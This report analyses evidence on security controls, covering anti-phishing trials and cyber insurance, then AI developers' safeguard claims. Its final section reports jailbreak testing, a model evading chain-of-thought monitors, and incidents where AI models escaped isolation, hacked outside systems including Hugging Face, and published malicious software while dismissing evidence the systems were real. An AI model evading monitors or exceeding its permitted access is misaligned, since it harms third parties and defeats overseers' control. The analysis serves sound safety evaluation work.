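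## Randomized trials of anti-phishing training

An insurer that chose at random which customers got a control would avoid the confounding that weakens comparisons of claims. In the earlier example of 1,000 attractive and 1,000 obscure firms, a control that halved the risk of a breach appeared to raise it by almost half. If a coin toss had decided which firms got the control, about 500 of each kind would have had it. Attackers would have breached 110 of the 1,000 firms with the control (11%) and 220 of the 1,000 without it (22%). This comparison gives the right answer even if nobody knows which firms are attractive, because the two groups contain about equal numbers of them. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow.

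Randomized trials are rare in security. Managers are reluctant to leave half of their staff or computers unprotected, and regulations may forbid it. Serious incidents are so infrequent that a trial needs a great many participants. An intruder who gets in through an unprotected computer can also damage protected ones on the same network, which hides the control's benefit.

Anti-phishing training is easier to test. Many firms already send their staff simulated phishing messages and record who clicks on the link. In "embedded" training, anyone who clicks is shown a page that explains the mistake. A firm can randomly choose who sees that page, and soon has thousands of clicks to count.

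### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial, which took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. For eight months, 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing message a month, drawn from a set of ten. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either generic or specific to the message they had just fallen for.

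Averaged over the ten messages, the trained groups clicked roughly 12% of the time and the control group 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for differences such as the message and the month, training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The effect is probably real, but it is small. The average click rate was almost the same for all four kinds of training, between 11.9% and 12.2%.

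The choice of message mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The conference talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff and Mirian, 2025) concluded that "whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate". A firm that sent the vacation message in January and the password message in December could report a 94% improvement even if nobody had learned anything. A control group prevents this error because its members receive the same messages as everyone else.

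The effect was probably small in part because people hardly looked at the material. Depending on the kind of training, they closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, although software that blocks the timing script may account for some of these. More than three-quarters of sessions lasted less than a minute, and people completed the training in only 24%. Embedded training also misses anyone who hasn't clicked yet. In a typical month about 10% of employees clicked, but 56% clicked at least once during the trial.

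Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had recently taken the organisation's compulsory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison wasn't randomized and included no one who had never taken the course. It is good evidence against a benefit that fades over a year, but it can't rule out a small lasting one.

### Why finishing the training is not a fair test

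Among people who received interactive training, those who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later messages than those who had not. The organisation randomized which training people were offered, but employees decided whether to finish it, so the difference may reflect who chose to finish rather than an effect of the training.

Suppose the exercise teaches nothing, but conscientious employees finish it and click on 12% of later phishing messages, while everyone else abandons it and clicks on 15%. Those who finished would be 20% less likely to click, but only because they were more conscientious to begin with.

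Ho and colleagues doubted that self-selection fully explained the result, because people who finished the static training did no better than those who didn't. But finishing the interactive exercise meant answering every question, while finishing a static page took little more than scrolling to a button, so the people who finished the exercise may have been more conscientious to begin with. The researchers left the question open. A firm could settle it by randomly choosing half of the people who click a phishing link, requiring them to finish the exercise, and comparing everyone in that half with everyone in the other.

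### Where other experiments disagree

UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes the trial as one of only two to use random assignment, but Ho and colleagues cite three earlier randomized trials. The smallest, by Caputo and colleagues in 2014, found no significant effect. The other two came from the Swiss university ETH Zurich and reached conclusions opposite to each other.

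The larger ETH trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months. Each received eight simulated phishing messages, and a random half saw a training page if they fell for one. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times, so training appeared to increase clicks by 16%. One possible reason is false confidence, since 43% of the survey respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

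Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then sent three simulated phishing messages to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Of the people in the control group who entered their details on a fake site at least once, 7.9% did so all three times, compared with 0.7% of those who got training. The difference is statistically significant, but it reflects only about ten people in the control group and one in the training group who failed all three times. Another group received only an email warning that a second failure would mean a compulsory course, and did about as well as the trained group. This suggests that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the lesson.

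The timing of the messages may explain part of the disagreement. They came at least two weeks apart in the six-week trial, about a month apart in San Diego and roughly two months apart in the 15-month trial. A reminder that wears off within weeks would help most in the six-week trial and least in the 15-month one. Timing can't explain why training made people worse, though, and the organisations differed in many other ways.

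A trial at an American financial technology firm tested courses that employees took before receiving a simulated phishing message. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. The title is too confident, because compliance rules limited the untrained group to 462 of the 12,511 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more, so a benefit as large as the one in San Diego is still possible. An early poster with about 4,000 participants, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, reported that interactive training increased reports of suspicious messages by 37%. In the full sample, the increase was about 11% and not statistically significant.

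Studies without an untrained group tend to report much larger benefits from training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that unsafe actions fell from 8.5% to 4.2% in six months among more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups to make it harder for colleagues to warn each other, but the result is still a before-and-after comparison. Hillman and colleagues also reported falling click rates in an Israeli experiment with about 5,000 employees and three messages. Ho and colleagues object that it had no true control group, so weaker messages could have caused the fall. The Israeli team also compared different training content and timing and found that neither made a significant difference, which agrees with the six-week ETH trial.

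Two studies from 2026 don't resolve the dispute. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns at an American university where everyone who clicked was sent to a training page. People who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that a click followed by training raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Because every click led to the training page, the data can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click.

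The other study, *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* by Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, tested a short message in a questionnaire at a Norwegian hospital. The message was meant to make staff notice the conflict between knowing about phishing and clicking anyway. Of the 32 people who saw it, 14 later clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who didn't see it (65%). With only 66 people, the data are compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a slight harm.

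### From clicks to breaches

All these trials measure responses to simulated messages as a proxy for breaches, and the choice of which response to measure can change the result. In the six-week ETH trial, training made no clear difference to clicks but reduced how often people went on to enter their details. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees clicked on 12.5% of messages but entered a password for only 3% of the messages that led to a login page. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports of phishing as well as clicks.

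Suppose an attacker sends a message to all 1,000 employees of a firm. Without training, 13.7% would click, and with it 12% would, a gap like the one in the San Diego trial. Training prevents 17 clicks, but 120 people still click. If one click is enough for a breach, the firm is almost certain to be breached with or without training.

Usually only some clicks lead to a breach. Let c be the share of recipients who click, q the chance that a click leads to a breach, and n the number of recipients. If the outcomes are independent,

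chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − cq)ⁿ

| Recipients | Chance that a click leads to a breach | Breach risk, untrained | Breach risk, trained | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 1% | 75% | 70% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12.8% | 11.3% | 12% |
| 10 | 100% | 77% | 72% | 6% |

Training reduces clicks by 12% in every row, but it reduces breaches by that much only if the firm's other defences stop nearly every click from causing a breach. Even that reduction may be overstated, because the outcomes of different clicks are rarely independent. If the other defences have a 1% chance of failing completely, and otherwise stop every click, the breach risk is 1% with or without training.

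A trial could count breaches directly, but it would have to randomize whole firms. If 1% of firms normally suffer a phishing breach each year and training cuts that rate by 6%, the trial would need about 420,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Click rates can also understate what training achieves. When an employee reports a phishing message, the firm has a chance to delete it from everyone else's inbox, so training that produced more or faster reports could prevent breaches without changing the click rate. From the speed of reports in the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues estimated that if attackers targeted 100 people at a firm of 1,000, the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Ho and colleagues didn't measure reporting, and Rozema and Davis found no significant improvement in it.

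### The case for training

Companies that sell training report much larger effects. KnowBe4 (2026), which also supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health, analysed 42 million simulated messages at 64,000 organisations. It reports that the share of employees likely to fall for phishing drops from 33.2% before training to 4.2% after a year. The company calls this a 79% reduction, although the drop between those two figures is 87%.

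The sample is very large, but KnowBe4 doesn't mention an untrained control group. Its 29-point drop is no larger than the gap between the least and most successful messages in San Diego, so easier-to-spot messages could explain it. That seems unlikely across so many organisations, so some of the improvement may be real. But employees may have learned to recognise the tests rather than real attacks, and organisations that keep training for a year may differ from those that stop.

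A better defence of training is that the randomized trials tested it as firms usually deliver it, and most people ignored it. Ho and colleagues accept that a very different method, such as instructor-led live lessons, might work much better. Requiring people to complete the training may not be enough on its own, since Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit from requiring it of the most susceptible employees. The control group in San Diego also received the simulated messages. If regular reminders produce most of the benefit, the control group would have shared some of it, and the 1.7 points would understate the whole programme's effect.

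### Other controls that firms could randomize

The 15-month ETH trial also tested a technical control. The company randomly assigned employees to see no warning, a short warning or a detailed warning above each simulated message. The groups were about equal in size and clicked 3,964, 1,427 and 1,289 times, respectively. The short warning cut clicks by 64%, far more than any training did in these trials. In practice the effect would probably be smaller, because the company put these warnings only on simulated phishing. A real filter would also flag some harmless messages, and staff might learn to ignore the warnings.

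Ho and colleagues recommend physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Firms could randomize both by employee, along with rules that block macros in Office documents. Firms seldom install such tools for everyone on the same day, so choosing the order at random would create a temporary control group at little extra cost. Backups and network monitoring protect a whole firm at once, so an insurer or a government would have to randomize among firms to test them.

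## Why insurers struggle to price a cyber catastrophe

Around 2000, several writers expected insurers to learn how well safeguards work by selling cover. Route Fifty (2000), a publication for government managers, observed that insurers had long had tables for fire, theft and flood, while information security had "so far defied such calculations". But the insurance market Lloyd's of London had just agreed to cover customers of the security firm Counterpane. Soo Hoo thought that as firms made claims, insurers would build similar tables for computer crime, and that "metrics of safeguard efficacy" would emerge from them. Schneier predicted in 2001 that insurers would offer discounts for secure products, and a 2008 report suggested using the size of each discount to measure how well the product worked.

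Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, checked whether these predictions had come true. They interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price. The underwriters based discounts on an overall view of a firm's security and could not quantify the effect of any single control. In a separate study of filings with US regulators, 45% of insurers' pricing formulas did not include security at all.

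### Ordinary losses

Insurers have done better at predicting the total cost of ordinary incidents. According to a white paper hosted by Moody's, which sells risk models, small, frequent losses are highly predictable. US insurers reported 56,323 claims in 2025 on 5.84 million policies, or about one per 100 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Losses came to 53% of premiums, which left money for expenses and profit. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) describes the worldwide business as profitable.

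Insurers can make a profit without having priced the whole risk correctly. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from two bodies that support financial regulators, explains that premiums also depend on competition and on how much risk insurers want to take. US prices fell for eight quarters in a row even as losses took a growing share of premiums. Some observers think insurers charge too much because they are unsure about future losses, while others think they charge too little because no true catastrophe has happened yet.

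### A thousand policies and one shared event

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, and the chance of more than 20 is about 0.15%.

Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year of a single event that hits every customer. That event adds an average of five claims a year (0.005 × 1,000). If the overall average is still ten, ordinary incidents account for the other five.

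| | Independent claims | With a shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim on each policy | 1% | 1% |
| Average claims a year | 10 | 10 |
| Claims in a typical year | about 10 | about 5 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 70 |
| Claims in the worst year in 200 | about 20 | 1,000 |

The insurer facing the shared event has fewer claims in almost every year. If it set its prices from 20 years of records, there would be a 90% chance that those records included no shared event. In that case, it would charge about half of what it needed to cover its average losses.

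Even an insurer that knew the average loss could not set its price from that alone. If each claim costs $100,000, average losses are $1 million a year, but the shared event would cost $100 million. If the insurer keeps that much in reserve, and investors want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, the reserve costs $5 million a year. The insurer would then have to charge about $6,000 per policy, although the average loss per policy is $1,000.

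Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier. With 2,000 independent policies, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the average to 22%. With the shared event, it stays at about 700%, because the new customers all claim in the same year as the old ones. Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti (2020), in *SoK: Cyber Insurance*, compare this to insuring every apartment in one building against fire.

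### Heavy tails

Losses also vary widely in size. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study in which half of large companies' claims exceeded about $283,000 and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million, 78 times as much. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough to account for much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, because the tallest person in a crowd adds little to the combined height.

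A rough calculation shows why this makes averages unreliable. Suppose losses follow a power law through those two points, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes claims about a fifth as common. The larger claims then cost about twice as much in total. The average therefore depends mostly on the largest losses, which may not have happened yet, and on whatever limits their size. Two points can't show that real claims follow this curve, but if they did, many years of ordinary claims would still leave the average uncertain.

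Researchers disagree about whether the tail is getting heavier. Wheatley and colleagues found that it was, while Edwards and colleagues found that it was not. A later paper by Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), measured breaches by the number of personal records exposed and concluded that breaches by outside attackers were becoming more frequent and more severe. It predicted that hackers would expose about 500 million US records in the second half of 2018, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual number was close to 500 million, which supports the middle of the forecast but is little evidence for or against the 5% chance.

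The number of records breached is also a proxy for cost. Wheatley and colleagues cite an estimate that a breach ten times as large costs only about six times as much, and another study that found costs were not getting worse. More recent figures from Pain and Romanosky show the median loss rising 15-fold in 15 years, to nearly $3 million. The average among the costliest tenth of incidents rose almost fivefold from 2008 to 2024, to over $28 million. Large losses have therefore grown in dollars but shrunk relative to typical ones. Neither trend shows how likely it is that a future loss will exceed all previous ones.

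### Shared suppliers and deliberate attackers

A single event can affect customers in different countries and industries if they use the same software or services. Three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers on which many firms run their systems, and each had a significant outage in 2025. In *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020), an actuary says that an insurer with a thousand policies needs to know whether all its customers use Amazon Web Services, and how much they rely on it. Customers often can't supply this information.

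Past claims can make the danger look small. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis analyzed 5,500 claims and found that incidents that began at a supplier accounted for 42% of ransomware reports but only 5% of the costs. In the example of 1,000 policies, the shared event would account for none of the costs in 199 years out of 200, although it causes half of the average loss.

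Attackers make the correlation between firms' losses harder to estimate. An attacker who wants to hit many firms can look for software they have in common, whereas a hurricane's path doesn't depend on which roof design most houses share.

AI may change these odds quickly. Before April 2026, Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Currat and colleagues warn that attackers with a similar model could exploit an unpatched flaw at thousands of insured firms at once. They add that defenders could use such models to fix flaws first. Past losses are therefore a poor guide to the risk, which could be higher or lower than they suggest.

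### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

In June 2017 attackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code, known as NotPetya, spread to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, and the insurance data firm PCS put insured losses at about $3 billion.

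Most of the insurers who received claims had not meant to cover cyber attacks. According to Currat and colleagues, about 85% of the insured losses came from claims on property policies that neither included nor excluded such attacks, a problem known as "silent cyber". These insurers had taken on a correlated risk without charging for it.

Some insurers refused to pay for losses from NotPetya. Woods and Moore describe a property insurer that rejected a claim on the grounds that the attack was a "hostile or war-like action". The food company Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, for refusing its claim on similar grounds and settled in 2022. The drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion, won in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023 because the judges held that the war exclusion applied only to military action. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in early 2024, before the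 state's highest court could rule.

A faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attack, caused the outage of July 2024. The firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. These figures exclude smaller companies and those outside the US.

Both events showed that one update can disrupt firms that have little else in common, but neither came close to bankrupting the insurance industry. Insurers can learn more from such cases by changing one detail and estimating the loss again, a method called counterfactual analysis. For instance, they might estimate what the CrowdStrike outage would have cost if the update had erased the computers' data. The result can suggest how bad an event could be, but not how likely it is.

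### How far the models disagree

Insurers estimate that probability with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible years and add up the losses in each. Cyber models rely much more on invented scenarios and expert judgement than hurricane models, which can draw on physics and long weather records. In Carrier Management (2018), two specialists at the broker Willis Re wrote that cyber modelling was at worst like educated guesswork. A year later, several vendors estimated losses for the same 46 US companies, and RMS (2019), one of the participants, reported no consensus on extreme events.

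Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens* (2023) compares three leading models, from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. Their estimates of the worldwide loss expected once in 200 years ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, according to Insurance Day's *Cyber catastrophe event could top $33bn*. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023) reports a fivefold range, starting at $5 billion, for a loss expected once in 50 years.

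These ranges overlap. The highest estimate puts a $20 billion loss at more often than once every 50 years, and the lowest at less often than once every 200 years. Switching models could therefore change an insurer's estimate of its risk by a factor of more than four.

Updates to the models did not settle the disagreement. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) found that Guidewire Cyence had removed some of the most severe events from its model to keep the extremes plausible, which greatly reduced its estimates. CyberCube's estimates of extreme losses had risen significantly because it now expected the largest events to hit more companies. Losses can be hard to estimate even when the event is known. After Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025, estimates of insured losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million.

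In *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role*, Johansmeyer (2024) objects that critics have offered little evidence that the models are wrong. He also thinks fears of catastrophe go well beyond experience. By his count, only 16 systemic cyber events had occurred since 1999, at a total inflation-adjusted cost of about $260 billion, whereas a single attack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion in one Lloyd's scenario. The record is a good reason to doubt that such disasters are common, but a disaster that happened once every 200 years on average would still have an 88% chance of not happening in a 25-year period.

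### Exclusions, bonds and a government backstop

Insurers have responded mainly by limiting what they cover. In 2019 Lloyd's began requiring policies to state whether they cover cyber risks. In the Bank of England's 2022 stress test, policies that didn't state this ("silent cyber") accounted for only about 7% of insurers' losses. Lloyd's also issued exclusions for losses from war and potentially from state-backed attacks outside war, because such attacks can spread widely. In late 2025 the international association of insurance regulators noted that courts might not yet have tested this wording. An insurer would also have to show who was behind an attack, which can be difficult. Insurers can use exclusions to protect themselves from ruin without measuring the risk, but customers then bear it.

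Insurers can also pass the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but let the insurer keep some or all of the investors' money if a specified catastrophe occurs. The first cyber catastrophe bonds appeared in 2023, and insurers sold more than $1.3 billion of them in 2025. That is 4% to 8% of the once-in-200-years loss in the 2023 comparison. The interest on a bond reflects the return investors want for bearing the risk, but it is not an independent measurement of that risk, because investors depend on catastrophe models that many of them distrust. Currat and colleagues describe this market as largely untested for systemic events.

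A government could act as a backstop by paying losses above some limit. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the US government promised to assess whether one was needed, but a dedicated federal scheme still appears to be only a proposal. In June 2026, Currat and colleagues wrote that public-private pools might be necessary for risks such as state-sponsored attacks. In September, Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, went further and said that extreme cyber losses that strike many customers at once exceed what the private sector can carry (Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*).

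The case for a backstop is that a government can borrow after a disaster and repay over decades, while an insurer must have the money ready. But cheap public cover could give firms less reason to avoid depending on the same supplier. The government would also have to decide what to charge for an event whose probability nobody knows. Swiss Re has a commercial interest in a backstop, since it would cover the losses that reinsurers find hardest to bear.

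### What a control is worth when losses are shared

Suppose the insurer with 1,000 policies wants to know which control its customers should adopt. Without any controls, ordinary incidents and the shared event each cause an average of five claims a year.

| Control | Ordinary claims | Shared claims, on average | True reduction | Reduction in a year with no shared event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 60% of ordinary incidents | 2 | 5 | 30% | 60% |
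| Prevents only the shared event | 5 | 0 | 50% | none |
| Stops 60% of ordinary incidents but has a 0.3% yearly chance of failing at every customer | 2 | 8 | none | 60% |

Ten years of claims data would almost always make the wrong control look better. There is at least a 92% chance that no shared event occurs in that time, and without one, the most valuable control appears useless while the one that achieves nothing overall appears to prevent most claims. A randomized trial would be misleading in the same way unless a shared event happened while it was running.

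CrowdStrike's customers took the kind of risk described in the last row. They installed its software to stop intrusions, and it may well have prevented more harm than the outage caused. But a comparison of claims from before July 2024 would have reflected the intrusions the software stopped and not the chance that it would fail everywhere at once.

A firm's own precautions may also matter less in a catastrophe. ICMIF, an association of mutual insurers, summarises Guy Carpenter's finding that in the models' most extreme events, affected firms are highly correlated and their individual characteristics are less distinct. NotPetya, for example, spread within companies partly through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, but it could also reach patched computers by using passwords it had collected from other machines on the same network.

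Insurers therefore need evidence other than claims data when they value protection against shared events. Currat and colleagues report that insurers increasingly ask customers for a list of their suppliers and for plans to switch if one fails. An insurer can use the lists to count the customers who would lose service together, and a customer can rehearse the switch to see whether it works. Neither the lists nor the rehearsal shows how likely a supplier is to fail.

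## Which lessons carry over to claims that an AI safeguard prevents catastrophe

Insurers struggle to price a cyber catastrophe because so few large events have occurred. AI developers have even less data, since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but they still have to decide whether their safeguards make one unlikely enough to release a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish part of their reasoning. They measure how safeguards perform in tests, then use judgement to draw conclusions about catastrophic harm from the results.

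### From test results to conclusions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets levels of dangerous ability and forbids releasing a model at the higher levels until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the top level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

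OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help that a model should refuse to give. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

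No calculation connects the 91.5% figure to that conclusion. Such a calculation would need estimates of how many people will try to misuse Astra, how many of them will get useful help, and how much damage they will then do. Instead, a group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and top management accepts or rejects the advice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies the security principle of defence in depth. It combines four protections: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. If one fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

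The 35 seconds cover only the last step. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have saved little of that time. OpenAI has since set such jobs to stop automatically when monitoring detects a connection, which removes the wait for a decision but still depends on detection.

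OpenAI's longer-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic's case on weapons has a similar gap, because it lists real protections but its risk rating is a judgement about what they achieve together. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons, especially biological ones. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic considered evidence on how available highly effective jailbreaks were and how it dealt with them. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments,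 covers a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had probably crossed the threshold for giving such people significant help. Anthropic listed its filters, access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses and protections against theft of the model, and rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

Another rating also depended heavily on judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Webull reports that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious label because it was less certain. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion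 of very low risk. That finding is about the argument and doesn't mean that the true risk was higher.

### Averages and persistent attackers

Annualized loss expectancy can be the same for a firm with frequent small losses and a firm with a small chance of ruin. A refusal rate has a related defect because it gives every request equal weight. Suppose people send a model a million harmful requests a year. All but ten would lead to petty crimes costing $100 each, or about $100 million in total. Each of the other ten has a 1% chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster, so together they add $1 billion of expected harm. A filter that stopped every petty request and missed the other ten would block 99.999% of harmful requests but leave about 91% of the expected harm.

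This lesson applies fully to AI safeguards. It matters more for them than for security controls in most firms, because the rare requests are the reason for having the safeguard.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If Astra had an independent 91.5% chance of refusing each jailbreak, someone who tried 20 would get at least one answer 83% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly corrects for this with a second kind of test, in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. Both kinds of test cover only the model, but OpenAI's products also have filters that make misuse harder. A score for the whole system over many attempts would be more useful than the score from either test.

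### Whose attacks the tests represent

FAIR's percentiles are meaningful only once the analyst names a population of attackers, and the same is true of refusal rates. OpenAI collected its fixed set of jailbreaks by having AI models attack earlier GPT models. It points out that older models were therefore bound to score badly, and warns that their scores don't represent real traffic. Some of the gap between 59% and 91.5% may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

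Human experts can be a much harder test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that worked generally against the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Six hours of work might put off a bored teenager, but it would be a very small obstacle for a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

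To build a weapon with a model's help, an attacker needs one skill to get past the filter and another to use the answer. A state laboratory might get past the filter easily but have little need for the model's help, while a novice might need the help but be unable to get it. The greatest concern is probably people in between, who can evade a filter, or pay someone who can, but could not build the weapon unaided. A test with typical students or hackers may include no one like this.

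If the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, developers have an advantage over banks because they own the attacker and can run it against their monitors as often as they like. OpenAI did this with Astra. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to, and it was less likely than Sol to put incriminating statements in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. A monitor's good record with Sol is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on Astra, and developers have to repeat the measurement with every model.

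### Safeguards that nobody can show to be unnecessary

Herley argued that no observation can refute the claim that a security measure is necessary. Anthropic's weapons protections fit this pattern, because the company adopted them when it could no longer rule out a danger. Years without an attack would not allow it to rule the danger out again, so safeguards of this kind are likely to accumulate, even though they have drawbacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI also expects Astra's checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

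The lesson transfers, but it is less damaging here than for password rules, as Mueller and Stewart's break-even method shows. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and would halve the risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of the catastrophe without it is at least one in a thousand. Experts whose estimates of that chance differ widely can still agree to keep the safeguard, as long as all their estimates are at least that high.

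Developers can also test narrower claims, for example by replaying past requests and counting the dangerous answers that a particular filter blocks and every other protection would let through. If the count is zero over many millions of requests, the filter may still matter against a rare attacker, but its supporters would at least have to say what kind of attacker they mean.

### Safeguards that were not working

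Woods and Seymour found that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Four incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026 support the same conclusion for AI. Its Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, all built by one outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

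Anyone who had checked only the instructions would have recorded the isolation as present. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been at fault, because they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The usual filters against hacking were also off, as is standard in exercises that measure how well a model can hack, so the most dangerous tests relied on the fewest protections.

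OpenAI had a similar failure in July. During an internal test of hacking skills, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have prevented this, but those safeguards weren't protecting the research model. Constantin reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model either, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

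The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters were off for these chats. The number of chats measures the size of the gap, not the resulting harm, and contractors are presumably less likely than strangers to want a weapon. But the filters' test scores would have been just as good throughout those months.

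FAIR-CAM's three factors fit these cases well. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests when it is running, covers 95% of traffic and works 98% of the time, it stops

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 92%

of requests that arrive at random, and perhaps none from someone who knows where the gap is. Developers mostly publish results that bear on the 99%. The other two factors are easier to measure, because a developer can search its own records for requests that no filter examined, and it could publish the share every month.

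### Scripted tests and unannounced ones

MITRE's evaluations show how products handle a known attacker for whom vendors can prepare. OpenAI's hacking exercises have the same limitation, since OpenAI designed them after the Hugging Face incident. Astra's clean result is encouraging, but it only covers situations like that incident. Even if Astra had passed 100 such tests, by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as 3% in similar situations, and there would be no limit for different ones. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

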